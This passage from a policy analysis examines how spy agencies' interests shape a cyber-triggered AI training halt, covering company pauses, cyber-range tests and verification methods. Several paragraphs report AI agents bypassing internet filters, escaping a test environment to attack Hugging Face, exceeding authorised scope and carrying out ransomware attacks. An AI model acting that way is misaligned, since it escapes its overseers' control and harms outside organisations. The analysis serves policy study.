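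Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said the June shutdown had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States. He said it raised the issue of technological sovereignty, and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. It isn't publicly known whether the British intelligence services also lost access. Allies that have seen Washington cut off their best model with a letter may be more inclined to build their own, and a halt would have to include each new developer.

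### Anthropic says it would pause, if others did

Anthropic, which supplies the NSA, has also said it supports a pause if everyone can verify it, but it isn't willing to stop alone. In February it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

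In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-part plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment.

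Anthropic can supply the NSA and still support a pause, because a halt to training would leave Mythos in use and the company's engineers at the agency. Anthropic might even benefit from a pause that stopped its rivals from advancing, which is one reason to judge its proposal by the details. It also demands verification, a condition that sceptics of arms control think no one can meet.

The Pentagon would probably dislike a pause that a company controlled. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in the spring that Anthropic was run by an "ideological lunatic" who shouldn't have "sole decision-making over what we do". He was talking about the company's limits on two military uses of Claude, and he would have even more reason to object if it withheld its next model altogether. An agreement between governments would be less open to that complaint, because elected leaders would make the decision.

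### What did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI came closer than any government to halting AI over its cyber capability. It announced several pauses with different scopes in August and September 2026.

| Announced | What stopped | Background | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level | Once the work met the controls |
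| 18 August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run of this kind | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities | After two weeks; the large run started again on 28 August |
| By 25 September | Other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models | Agents that got past their restrictions | When OpenAI is confident in extra safeguards |

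Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, gives a model much of its practice at long tasks such as hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pauses, which were short and didn't keep Astra from the public for long. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's pause in late September was broader, but it had less to do with how well a model finds flaws. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to incidents over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI responded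 to what its models had done, whereas a cyber trigger would respond to what they could do. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

OpenAI made these decisions itself. Nothing public suggests that a government ordered the pauses, and no intelligence agency is known to have objected to them. This is only weak evidence that none objected, because an agency would more likely complain to the company privately than in public. Agencies also had little reason to object in August, since any models they were using still worked and OpenAI's competitors kept training theirs.

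The September pause is a slightly better test because it covered running some models as well as training them. An agency that relied on one of those models could have lost it in the middle of an operation. But OpenAI's description, "our most capable models", doesn't make clear which outside customers, if any, the pause affected. It isn't known whether an intelligence service was among the first testers of Astra's full cyber abilities, or whether any service kept its access during the pause.

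Anthropic also decided for itself to take similar steps, on a smaller scale. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests of its models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This followed its disclosure that its models had broken into real organisations during tests.

### "Not going to be putting on brakes"

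Trump opposed a general slowdown. In late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

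His refusal is clear and on the record, but it is evidence of the president's views, not the NSA's. He had economic and political reasons to want fast progress long before Mythos existed, so he didn't need an intelligence agency to talk him out of a halt. The June order praised growth and rejected "overly burdensome regulation" before it addressed security.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, made a more ambiguous case at a conference in September. CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* reports that he described the United States and its allies as buying time to make their systems more secure. People who favour a halt often say the same thing. But Cairncross wanted to gain the time by staying ahead and keeping the technology away from adversaries, and he warned that a country that falls behind finds it much harder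 to catch up. He treated defence and competition together, as many officials probably do.

After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

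An incident channel lets one government tell another, for example, that a runaway AI agent and not a military unit is attacking its hospitals. That could prevent a dangerous mistake without requiring either side to limit anything. The Dialogue could become a place to negotiate a halt, but the announcement contained no commitment to stop training. The same month, American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of illegally copying the abilities of American models. Rivals can hold talks during such a dispute, but the accusation doesn't suggest they were close to a deal.

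Britain remained among the first to get access to new models. Its AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, The Next Web reported on 28 September. Such testing lets Britain assess independently what the models can do without training them itself, but British officials would learn less about new models if an American halt stopped the supply.

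In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The appointment gives the official who oversees the intelligence agencies more responsibility for AI, and he could have a large say in the response to any proposed halt. Clayton might speak for agencies that want better models, but he might also know more than most about what those models could do to the United States.

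### Which acts look like resistance?

Of the official acts, the June memorandum best fits the idea of resistance to a halt. Its stated aim of an enduring advantage would be hard to reconcile with an agreed stop, and its protection of systems already in use would rule out most bans on using them. Trump's promise not to slow AI down is a plainer refusal, but he spoke as a president who wants growth and an American lead, and neither his promise nor the memorandum mentions secret software flaws.

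The NSA's use of Mythos shows that it wanted the tool, and so does the push for early access to new models, if the reports about the drafts are right. Such an agency could oppose a halt because it wants the next model, or accept one because it already has a good model and wants others to stop there. Its behaviour in 2026 would look the same in both cases.

Ordinary caution explains the June shutdown and the limits on GPT-5.6 better than a wish to protect a stockpile does. The restrictions favoured Americans and trusted organisations, as one would expect from a government competing with China. The White House could have objected to sharing Mythos more widely out of caution, to protect a stockpile, or just because officials didn't want to wait for computing time.

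None of these acts was a response to a proposal to halt AI over its cyber capability. The agencies may have argued about such a halt in private, and the classified annex might show how much they depend on new models. Even less is public about the Chinese services, whose use of AI is known mostly from reports by American companies and officials. Better evidence would be an agency's written comments on a draft halt, or testimony from someone present when officials discussed one.

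## Can a trigger be measured without revealing what agencies hold?

Before a cyber trigger can start a halt, someone has to show that a model has reached the stated level. The evidence could come from tests on artificial networks, counts of new flaws found in real software, actual attacks, or classified assessments. An intelligence agency would care which kind is used, because some could expose flaws it is keeping secret. Outsiders would worry that an agency that wants the next model could delay or distort evidence that only it can see.

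### A network built to be attacked

The best-documented artificial network is The Last Ones, built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has about 20 machines on four subnets, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A model starts with access to the network and a set of standard hacking tools, and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides into nine milestones. The steps include mapping the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering programs.

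AISI planted the test's weaknesses itself, so the test needs no real zero-day and an agency loses nothing when a model passes. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos did twice as well. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave results for a much harder network.

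| Network | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial network | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
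| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so a result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate was 30 percent, an assessor who ran Mythos only three times would have seen no complete run about a third of the time, since $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. An agency could therefore delay a trigger just by arguing for fewer attempts.

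It could also argue for a tighter limit on how long a model can work during a test. Models do better when they can work for longer, and testers measure that work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have cut off at least half of its runs. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have made it look far weaker. AISI uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tests to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Any trigger would have to fix the token and time limits in advance.

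After Mythos completed The Last Ones, AISI concluded in April that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. But nobody was defending the test network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The result is also weak evidence that the model can find unknown flaws in real software, because spotting a weakness that a test designer planted is much easier than spotting one that a browser's maker has missed for ten years. Failures can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos didn't complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test never showed whether it could attack the industrial part.

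AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range has no planted route, so the models had to form and test their own ideas about how to get in. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. No security staff were watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and the machines ran patches from before September. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC said the result wasn't proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

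Because the patches were old, a model could have used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed by the time of the test. Even Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence that a model can find zero-days. If AISI brought the patches up to date, the test would be better evidence, but it would no longer be harmless to an agency. A model that got through fully patched Windows machines might have used a real zero-day, which would then be in AISI's records. Because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, someone there might recognise the flaw as one of the agency's own.

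A fixed test also goes out of date quickly. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An agency could use this to justify delay, insisting that the old test was too easy and that nobody should act until a harder one was ready.

### Counting flaws in real software

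A count of new flaws directly measures discovery in software that people use, but it depends heavily on how much software is searched and who checks the results. Anthropic's total from scanning 1,000 open-source projects would have been higher if the same model had scanned 2,000. A fair count would need a fixed list of products, a fixed budget and independent checking, and the products would have to be about equally buggy each time.

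Publishing only the total number of flaws would reveal very little about a stockpile, but the list behind that total is much more revealing. An agency that could read the list before the patches came out would learn which of the flaws it held were about to be fixed. If it asked for an entry to be held back, it would reveal that it cared about that flaw. And if the rule counted flaws that agencies found with their own models, each agency would have to report how many it had found, which is close to reporting how many it had kept.

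An agency could lower the count without lying by running its own model on classified computers and leaving the results out, or by arguing that a suspected flaw doesn't count until someone has built an exploit for it. The American disclosure rules already allow that argument.

A safer way to measure discovery would be to use flaws that software makers have just patched. A tester would give the model the old version of a program and see whether it could find the flaw unaided. The flaw would already be public, so the test would reveal no secrets. However, the model must not have seen the patch in training, so the tester would need new flaws for every new model. The test would also lean towards flaws that other people can find, while some stockpiled flaws may have stayed secret because they are harder to find.

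### Attacks as evidence

An attack that shows what AI can do could trigger a halt. This trigger would measure harm that had already happened, and the timing of the halt would depend largely on how quickly investigators could establish AI's part in the attack.

On 27 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, announced that some of its online services were disrupted. It later confirmed a cyber attack. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating his statement as a completed forensic finding, and the government hasn't publicly identified the tools or the attackers. If a minister's first statement were enough to trigger a halt, the halt could be based on a mistake, but waiting for the full investigation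 might take months.

A trigger based on attacks would also measure something other than the discovery of flaws. The NCSC said that the weaknesses exploited in recent AI-assisted attacks were not new, and that the tools did nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't do, though they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Such attacks could do enormous harm without using a zero-day, and they might not require a frontier model.

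The number of reports is also an unreliable measure. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may reflect more attention to AI. The government plans to require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, which would raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

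An investigation can threaten a stockpile if the attacker used a flaw that an agency also holds, or if the agency was itself the attacker. Investigators would want to publish how the intruder got in so that others could patch. Agencies often have the best intelligence on who carried out an attack and with what tools. They could delay a trigger for as long as they liked by calling AI's role unconfirmed, and outsiders would find it hard to dispute this.

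### When only agencies can see the evidence

Agencies can run tests that nobody else can, including tests against copies of real military networks. Their stockpiles also give them an unusually good set of test questions. The flaws in them are real, and because they are secret, they are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

Suppose an agency holds $n = 20$ flaws in a particular browser. It runs a new model on the browser, and the model finds $m = 300$ flaws, of which $k = 6$ are among the agency's 20. If both sets are random samples of everything there is to find, the total number of findable flaws is roughly

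$$N = \frac{n \times m}{k} = \frac{20 \times 300}{6} = 1{,}000$$

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The result would help show how much of the supply of flaws AI has already found, which public counts can't. The estimated total would be too high if the agency's flaws were unusually hard for models to find, but the fraction alone, 6 in 20, would still show how fast the stockpile was losing its secrecy.

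But the agency couldn't safely publish its calculation, because anyone who knew $N$, $m$ and $k$ could work out that it held 20 flaws in that browser. It could publish only whether the model had reached the level. That would reveal very little, but outsiders would have to take the agency's word for the result.

The public saw an example of this in December 2026, when the NSA called AI companies' discoveries about encryption a significant threat, while a joint statement it had also signed played down the danger. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an official declined to name the companies and that it was unclear what they had found.

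In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam reconciles the two statements by saying they are about different questions, because the NSA was worried about messages that adversaries steal now and decrypt later. But if a halt had depended on whether AI had created a "significant" threat to encryption, one statement would have supported halting and the other would have counted against it, and no outsider could have checked the mathematics to see which to rely on.

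### An assessor that wants the model

In the United States, developers test their own models, and private firms test them too. The Commerce Department has a civilian testing centre, CAISI, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, and Energy Department laboratories have classified facilities. The NSA has the strongest formal position because the June 2026 executive order lets its director decide which models count as covered frontier models.

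The NSA currently gains from a positive finding, because the company may then offer the government the model before its other partners get it. If a positive finding started a halt instead, the NSA would not get the next model. Its record under the current order therefore can't show whether it would judge a trigger honestly. It might even label models too quickly now and too slowly once a label could start a halt. The NSA's defensive staff could oppose such delay, but the same director oversees both them and the agency's hackers.

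The NSA isn't the only assessor with an interest in the result. A developer may want to avoid a halt, or want one that hurts a competitor. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the large defence contractor Booz Allen, ranks AI models on a "Cyber Weapon Index" and urges the United States to build "cyber overmatch". Booz Allen sells cyber services to the government and stands to profit if officials agree. AISI, the British tester, also has ties to a user, since GCHQ gets its access to Mythos through AISI. But AISI publishes its caveats, which outsiders can use to challenge its assessments.

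Honest assessors can also disagree. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as meeting the Critical threshold, and AISI said its results supported this rating (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The private tester Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Each tester chose its own targets. If a treaty used the word "hardened" without naming the targets, whoever picked them would decide whether the trigger had been met.

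One remedy is to involve more assessors. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the government's early review but recommends making the process as transparent as possible. It also proposes a new government-funded research centre that could examine a model's training data and internal workings. The centre could challenge an agency's finding if it had its own experts and didn't depend on the NSA for test data.

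### Sealing evidence with a hash

Suppose an AI company wants to prove in 2028 that its model found a serious flaw in November 2026, without revealing the flaw before a patch exists. It can use a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can recover the text from the hash.

1. The company writes a description of the flaw, $d$, and generates a long random string, $r$.
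2. It calculates $h = H(r \,\|\, d)$, the hash of the two joined together.
3. It publishes $h$ somewhere that records the date, such as a newspaper.
4. When the patch is out, it publishes $d$ and $r$. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches.

The random string stops rivals from guessing what was hashed. Without it, a rival could hash millions of likely descriptions, such as "buffer overflow" followed by the name of each function in a well-known program, and look for a match.

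The match proves that someone had the description by that date, but not that a model found the flaw, because the company might have bought it from a broker or an employee might have found it by hand. The hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real, which someone would have to test. A dishonest company could also publish 1,000 hashes of vague guesses and later open only those that turned out to be right. A rule requiring everyone to open every hash eventually could stop this, but an intelligence agency would never agree to it.

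Two agencies can't find out whether they hold the same flaw by comparing hashes. Changing a single letter changes the whole hash, and two people would never describe a flaw in exactly the same words. Even if they did, the random strings would make the hashes differ. The agencies could agree on a standard form for descriptions and leave out the random string, but then the guessing attack would work again. Cryptographers have better ways to compare secret lists, which reveal only the entries that both sides hold. These methods still need standard descriptions, and a dishonest agency could fill its list with guesses to find out what the other one had.

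The dates on which an agency publishes hashes can also reveal information. If it published 40 hashes in the week after it got a new model, observers could guess what the model was for. A hash that stayed sealed for five years would suggest that the agency was still using the flaw. The agency could hide these patterns by publishing the same number of hashes every month, some of them fake, but then the number would no longer measure how many flaws it had found.

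### Proving a flaw without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs go further than hashes. They let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. For a software flaw, the statement could be:

> I know an input $x$ that makes program $P$ do something forbidden within $T$ steps.

The program is public, but only the prover knows the input. "Something forbidden" might mean writing to memory that the program shouldn't touch. The prover runs the program on the secret input and records every step. Software turns the computer's rules into a very large set of equations, and the prover shows that the record satisfies all of them. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the record.

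Researchers have made this work on real flaws. In the 2023 paper *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues produced proofs for Heartbleed and other known flaws in old versions of widely used software. In *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues showed that a prover doesn't need the program's source code. Their demonstration used a small processor of the kind found in embedded devices.

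Proving that a flaw exists takes more computation as the number of program steps grows, so a flaw that appears only after a browser has run for several minutes would be far harder to prove than one in a small program. *Cheesecloth* reduces this work by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran, but an agency might not want to reveal even that. The verifier also has to know which program the proof is about. If the NSA proved that it had a flaw in a particular router, the router's maker and rival intelligence services would start looking for it, probably with AI.

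A correct proof can also leave important questions unanswered. It shows that a program misbehaves, which might mean a harmless crash or a complete takeover, depending on how the prover defined "forbidden". It can't show that the maker is unaware of the flaw. Like a hash, it shows what the prover has but not how the prover got it. To prove that a model found the flaw unaided, the prover would have to prove every calculation the model made, perhaps over tens of millions of tokens, which seems far out of reach for frontier models. Having a trusted tester watch the model work would be much easier.

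### Who should hear about it first?

Even good evidence has to reach someone who can act on it. While President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposed a reporting channel. Company staff, government testers and independent researchers would report dangerous AI abilities to an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The office would sort the reports and pass them to agencies and companies that could respond. Developers of models above a certain size would have to report their test results.

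Under the proposal, the channel would receive an estimated 100 to 1,000 reports a year and have a starting budget of $8 million. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, enough to review each one properly. The number is manageable because the reports would describe what models can do, whereas Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse, collects individual flaws. This also makes the channel easier for an agency to accept, because a company could report that its model breaks into simulated networks without listing any flaws in real products.

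But the proposal wouldn't restrict what companies do. In its main example, a company finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in simulated systems. CISA receives the report, confirms the finding, and arranges for the model to search critical infrastructure for flaws to patch. Using the model more may be the right response for defenders, but a halt would need the same report to start a different process. The Trump administration has also revoked the order that gave the bureau its existing reports, so Congress would have to provide a new legal basis.

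If a single coordinator receives all the reports, it can also delay a trigger. If the reports went to several bodies at once, including one outside the security services, an agency couldn't delay a trigger just by leaving a report unread.

### What could agencies accept?

Every kind of evidence can lead to a halt that wasn't needed or miss a model that should have caused one.

| Evidence | How easily an agency could accept it | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
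|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial network with planted flaws | Easily, since it exposes no real flaws | A model passes but couldn't beat alert defenders | A model finds zero-days but gets lost in a long attack |
| Recently patched flaws | Fairly easily | A model remembers the patch from training | A model finds rare flaws that the test doesn't include |
| Count of new flaws | With difficulty, if the list includes its own | More searching looks like a better model | Agencies and companies keep their findings secret |
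| Attacks in the world | With difficulty, if investigators might expose its methods | Officials blame AI too soon | The proof comes after the damage |
| Classified assessment | Easily, if it controls the result | An agency exaggerates the danger to get early access | An agency plays down the danger to keep its tools improving |

Agencies could probably accept artificial networks and classified assessments most easily, because an artificial network contains nothing from their stockpiles and a classified assessment leaves them in charge. Only the artificial network gives outsiders a result they can check, so it should be the main test. A second test, using recently patched flaws, should measure discovery. A civilian body should run both under limits that everyone has agreed beforehand.

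The rules could still let agencies use classified evidence, but only to bring the trigger forward. An agency wouldn't have to explain which flaws it had tested, and it couldn't use the evidence to overrule public test results that met the trigger. This wouldn't stop an agency from keeping quiet about a dangerous model that the public tests had missed.

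## Can a halt leave agencies' interests intact and still bind?

Even if governments agree on how to test models, they still have to decide what must stop when a model tests positive. They may never sign a draft that concedes nothing to their security services, but granting everything the services want may leave dangerous work untouched. The six designs below are possible compromises. Each needs to be acceptable to a security service, stop dangerous training, and let a rival government check compliance.

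The same scenario can test them all. An American company's model passes the agreed tests for finding and exploiting software flaws on 1 March, and a Chinese company's model passes on 1 April. Each company is preparing a more powerful successor. Both governments have signed the agreement, and each government's duties begin when its country's leading model passes. The NSA can use the American model, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) can use the Chinese one.

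### An exemption for security work

A security service would expect an exemption, because recent AI laws contain one. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) lets each country that joins exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though these must still comply with international law. Article 3(4) of the convention states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024), which requires makers to report exploited flaws, also exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence.

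These exemptions cover contractors as well as governments. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, mentions private entities. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's clause a "blanket exemption" and notes that the official explanatory report applies it to any type of entity.

If a halt had a similar clause, a company could keep training like this:

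1. On 1 March the American company stops its commercial training, as the halt requires.
2. On 2 March it signs a Pentagon contract for a model that will find flaws in military networks.
3. It restarts the same training on the same chips, with the same staff.
4. The agency uses the finished model in secret. The company keeps what its engineers learned and builds a commercial version when the halt ends.

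The Chinese company could do the same in April with a contract from the MSS.

The EU law exempts only systems marketed "exclusively" for security purposes, so the company would lose the exemption if it also sold the contract model to banks. But it could still use the same methods and code in its next commercial model. The convention's phrase "related to" is easier to interpret broadly, since almost any model that finds flaws has something to do with national security.

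Both texts also leave out most research. The EU law excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The convention excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exclusions make sense in rules about how AI affects people once it is in use. In a halt, they would exempt the training itself, even by a company without a Pentagon contract.

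Courts may narrow the European exemption. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the exemption conflicts with EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security. But no court has authority over both the NSA and the MSS.

A rival couldn't check compliance either. If Chinese satellites showed an American data centre running at full power, the US government could reply that the work was exempt and secret. Both sides would probably keep training, and each would assume that the other was doing so.

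A narrower exemption could limit each government training run to a fixed amount of computing, perhaps a hundredth of what the largest run before the halt used. An agency could then adapt an existing model to unusual military equipment but not build its successor. Inspectors could check how much computing a run used without asking about its purpose. But the agency probably wanted the exemption to get the next model, which this limit would rule out.

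### Stopping training but keeping existing models

A halt that covers only new training would leave the NSA with the March model and the MSS with the April one, but neither agency would get a newer model. Software makers could keep using both models to find and patch flaws.

American companies would stop on 1 March, while the Chinese company carried on and caught up during the month between the two results. If ability doubles every four months, as in the earlier illustration, a month's lead is worth about 19 percent. That is small, but the NSA might still want everyone to stop on 1 March. The Chinese company would then be a few weeks from finishing and might be tempted to continue in secret. A pass on 1 April would look suspicious without proving anything, because the company could have finished training in February and tested the model later. If both countries had to register large training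 runs in advance, with start and end dates, the record would help settle whether the company had trained past 1 March.

The agreement would also have to define training. After a model's main training, companies improve it with reinforcement learning, and much of the computing for this goes into running the model on practice tasks. From outside, a data centre doing this can look like one that is serving customers, so inspectors would need access to the machines or their records to tell the difference.

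AI systems can also improve without further training, for example through a better harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to tools, memory and a workspace so that it can carry out long tasks. Aspen Digital, a technology programme at the Aspen Institute, describes how Niels Provos, a security researcher, used a harness with ordinary commercial models to reproduce findings from Mythos. Aisle, a security start-up, claims to have used widely available models to match or beat Mythos on some open-source programs.

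Reproducing a known finding is usually easier than discovering it, so this may overstate what harnesses can do. But an agency could still expect some progress during a halt, which should make the halt easier to accept. The same progress would make the halt less effective, since the April model might be much better at hacking by December without further training.

Despite these problems, a halt on training addresses the danger more directly than any other design. It can also be partly verified, because the largest training runs are hard to hide.

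### Waiting until a model can attack on its own

Governments could set the threshold at autonomous attack, so that training would stop only when a model could break into a defended network and reach a goal there without human help. A model could find any number of flaws without triggering a halt.

An intelligence agency would prefer this threshold because it could keep improving its search for flaws. Defenders could too, which is a legitimate reason to choose it. Governments could also test for attack ability on networks built for the purpose.

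In the scenario, both models pass a test of finding and exploiting flaws, but neither has passed a test of autonomous attack, so no halt would begin in March or April. Both companies would train successor models, and by the time one of these passed the attack test, each service would have a better flaw-finding model and possibly thousands of new flaws.

The two abilities may also arrive close together. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which requires them to find and exploit software flaws. In July 2026, the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face without any new training. According to Aspen Digital, they spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

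That month the security company Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. During the attack, the agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds. If either incident counted, the threshold was crossed in 2026. But if both were ruled out because the targets weren't defended well enough, an intelligence agency could accept the treaty and then argue that each new incident fell short too.

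A rival would find this threshold harder to verify than a plain halt on training, because it would have to trust the other country's attack tests as well as watch for hidden training. A developer could make its model look weak just by testing it without a good harness.

### Giving access only to approved users

Controlled access doesn't stop training. In March the American company would offer its model to the NSA and a few hundred approved companies. In April the Chinese company would do the same for the MSS and Chinese firms. Both companies would keep training successor models.

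A service on the list would like this arrangement, but it would keep its advantage only if other developers kept their models closed too. In June 2026 a Chinese company released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Britain's AI Security Institute judged it four to seven months behind the frontier. If the Chinese company in the scenario published its model on 2 April, anyone could use it, and nobody could recall the copies.

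Lists can also exclude people who need help urgently. When Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic analysis, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Dodge and Hochberg raise another problem with supervised sharing. They argue that President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme was meant to spread nuclear technology for peaceful use, but some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. An approved company could likewise use a model to find and fix flaws in its products, then pass some of those flaws to its own government.

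American legislators have proposed stronger controls. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow them, suspend them or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do so if a model was capable of causing catastrophic harm. The Frontier Act, introduced the same day, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These powers could help the United States enforce a halt at home, but they wouldn't help China check who was using an American model. The US government would be least willing to discuss use by an intelligence agency.

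### A halt that lasts until people patch

A halt could also last until software makers had fixed the flaws that the new models found. This would give it a clear purpose and a condition for ending. This design could harm agencies the most, because any of the fixes might close a flaw that an agency was secretly using.

Suppose there is a backlog of $F$ confirmed flaws, makers patch $p$ a month, and existing models find $n$ more a month. Clearing the backlog would take

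$$T = \frac{F}{p-n}$$

months. With 12,000 flaws in the backlog, 1,500 patches a month and 500 new discoveries, the halt would last a year. With 1,250 new discoveries it would last four years, and with 1,500 or more it would never end. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why "until everything is patched" is a bad rule. The parties would need a fixed list of essential products, a target such as 90 percent of serious flaws, and a latest end date.

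Disclosure would also expose people while they waited for repairs. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that, on average, attackers now exploit flaws less than a day after disclosure. It also reports that the median time to fully resolve flaws that CISA lists as already under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. A rule requiring the release of thousands of reports at once could therefore help attackers for weeks.

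Governments have already accepted a mild version of the duty to report. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, proposed norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. They recommended that states encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information about available remedies (United Nations, 2015; ICT4Peace, *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report*, 2021). The norms are "voluntary, non-binding" (Savage, *2015 GGE Norms*).

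The reporting norm does not oblige a state to disclose the flaws it finds itself. The NSA was using EternalBlue when an American expert helped write the norm. China's compulsory reporting system is also compatible with it, even though some reports can reach the Ministry of State Security. An agency can easily accept a rule like this because the rule doesn't require it to give up anything.

Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (February 2017) went much further, proposing a binding agreement that would make governments report flaws to vendors "rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them." It also proposed an independent body, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to publish evidence about which state was behind an attack. That body could expose a government caught using a secret flaw but not one that kept the flaw unused, so the proposal had no way to check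 compliance with its own rule against stockpiles.

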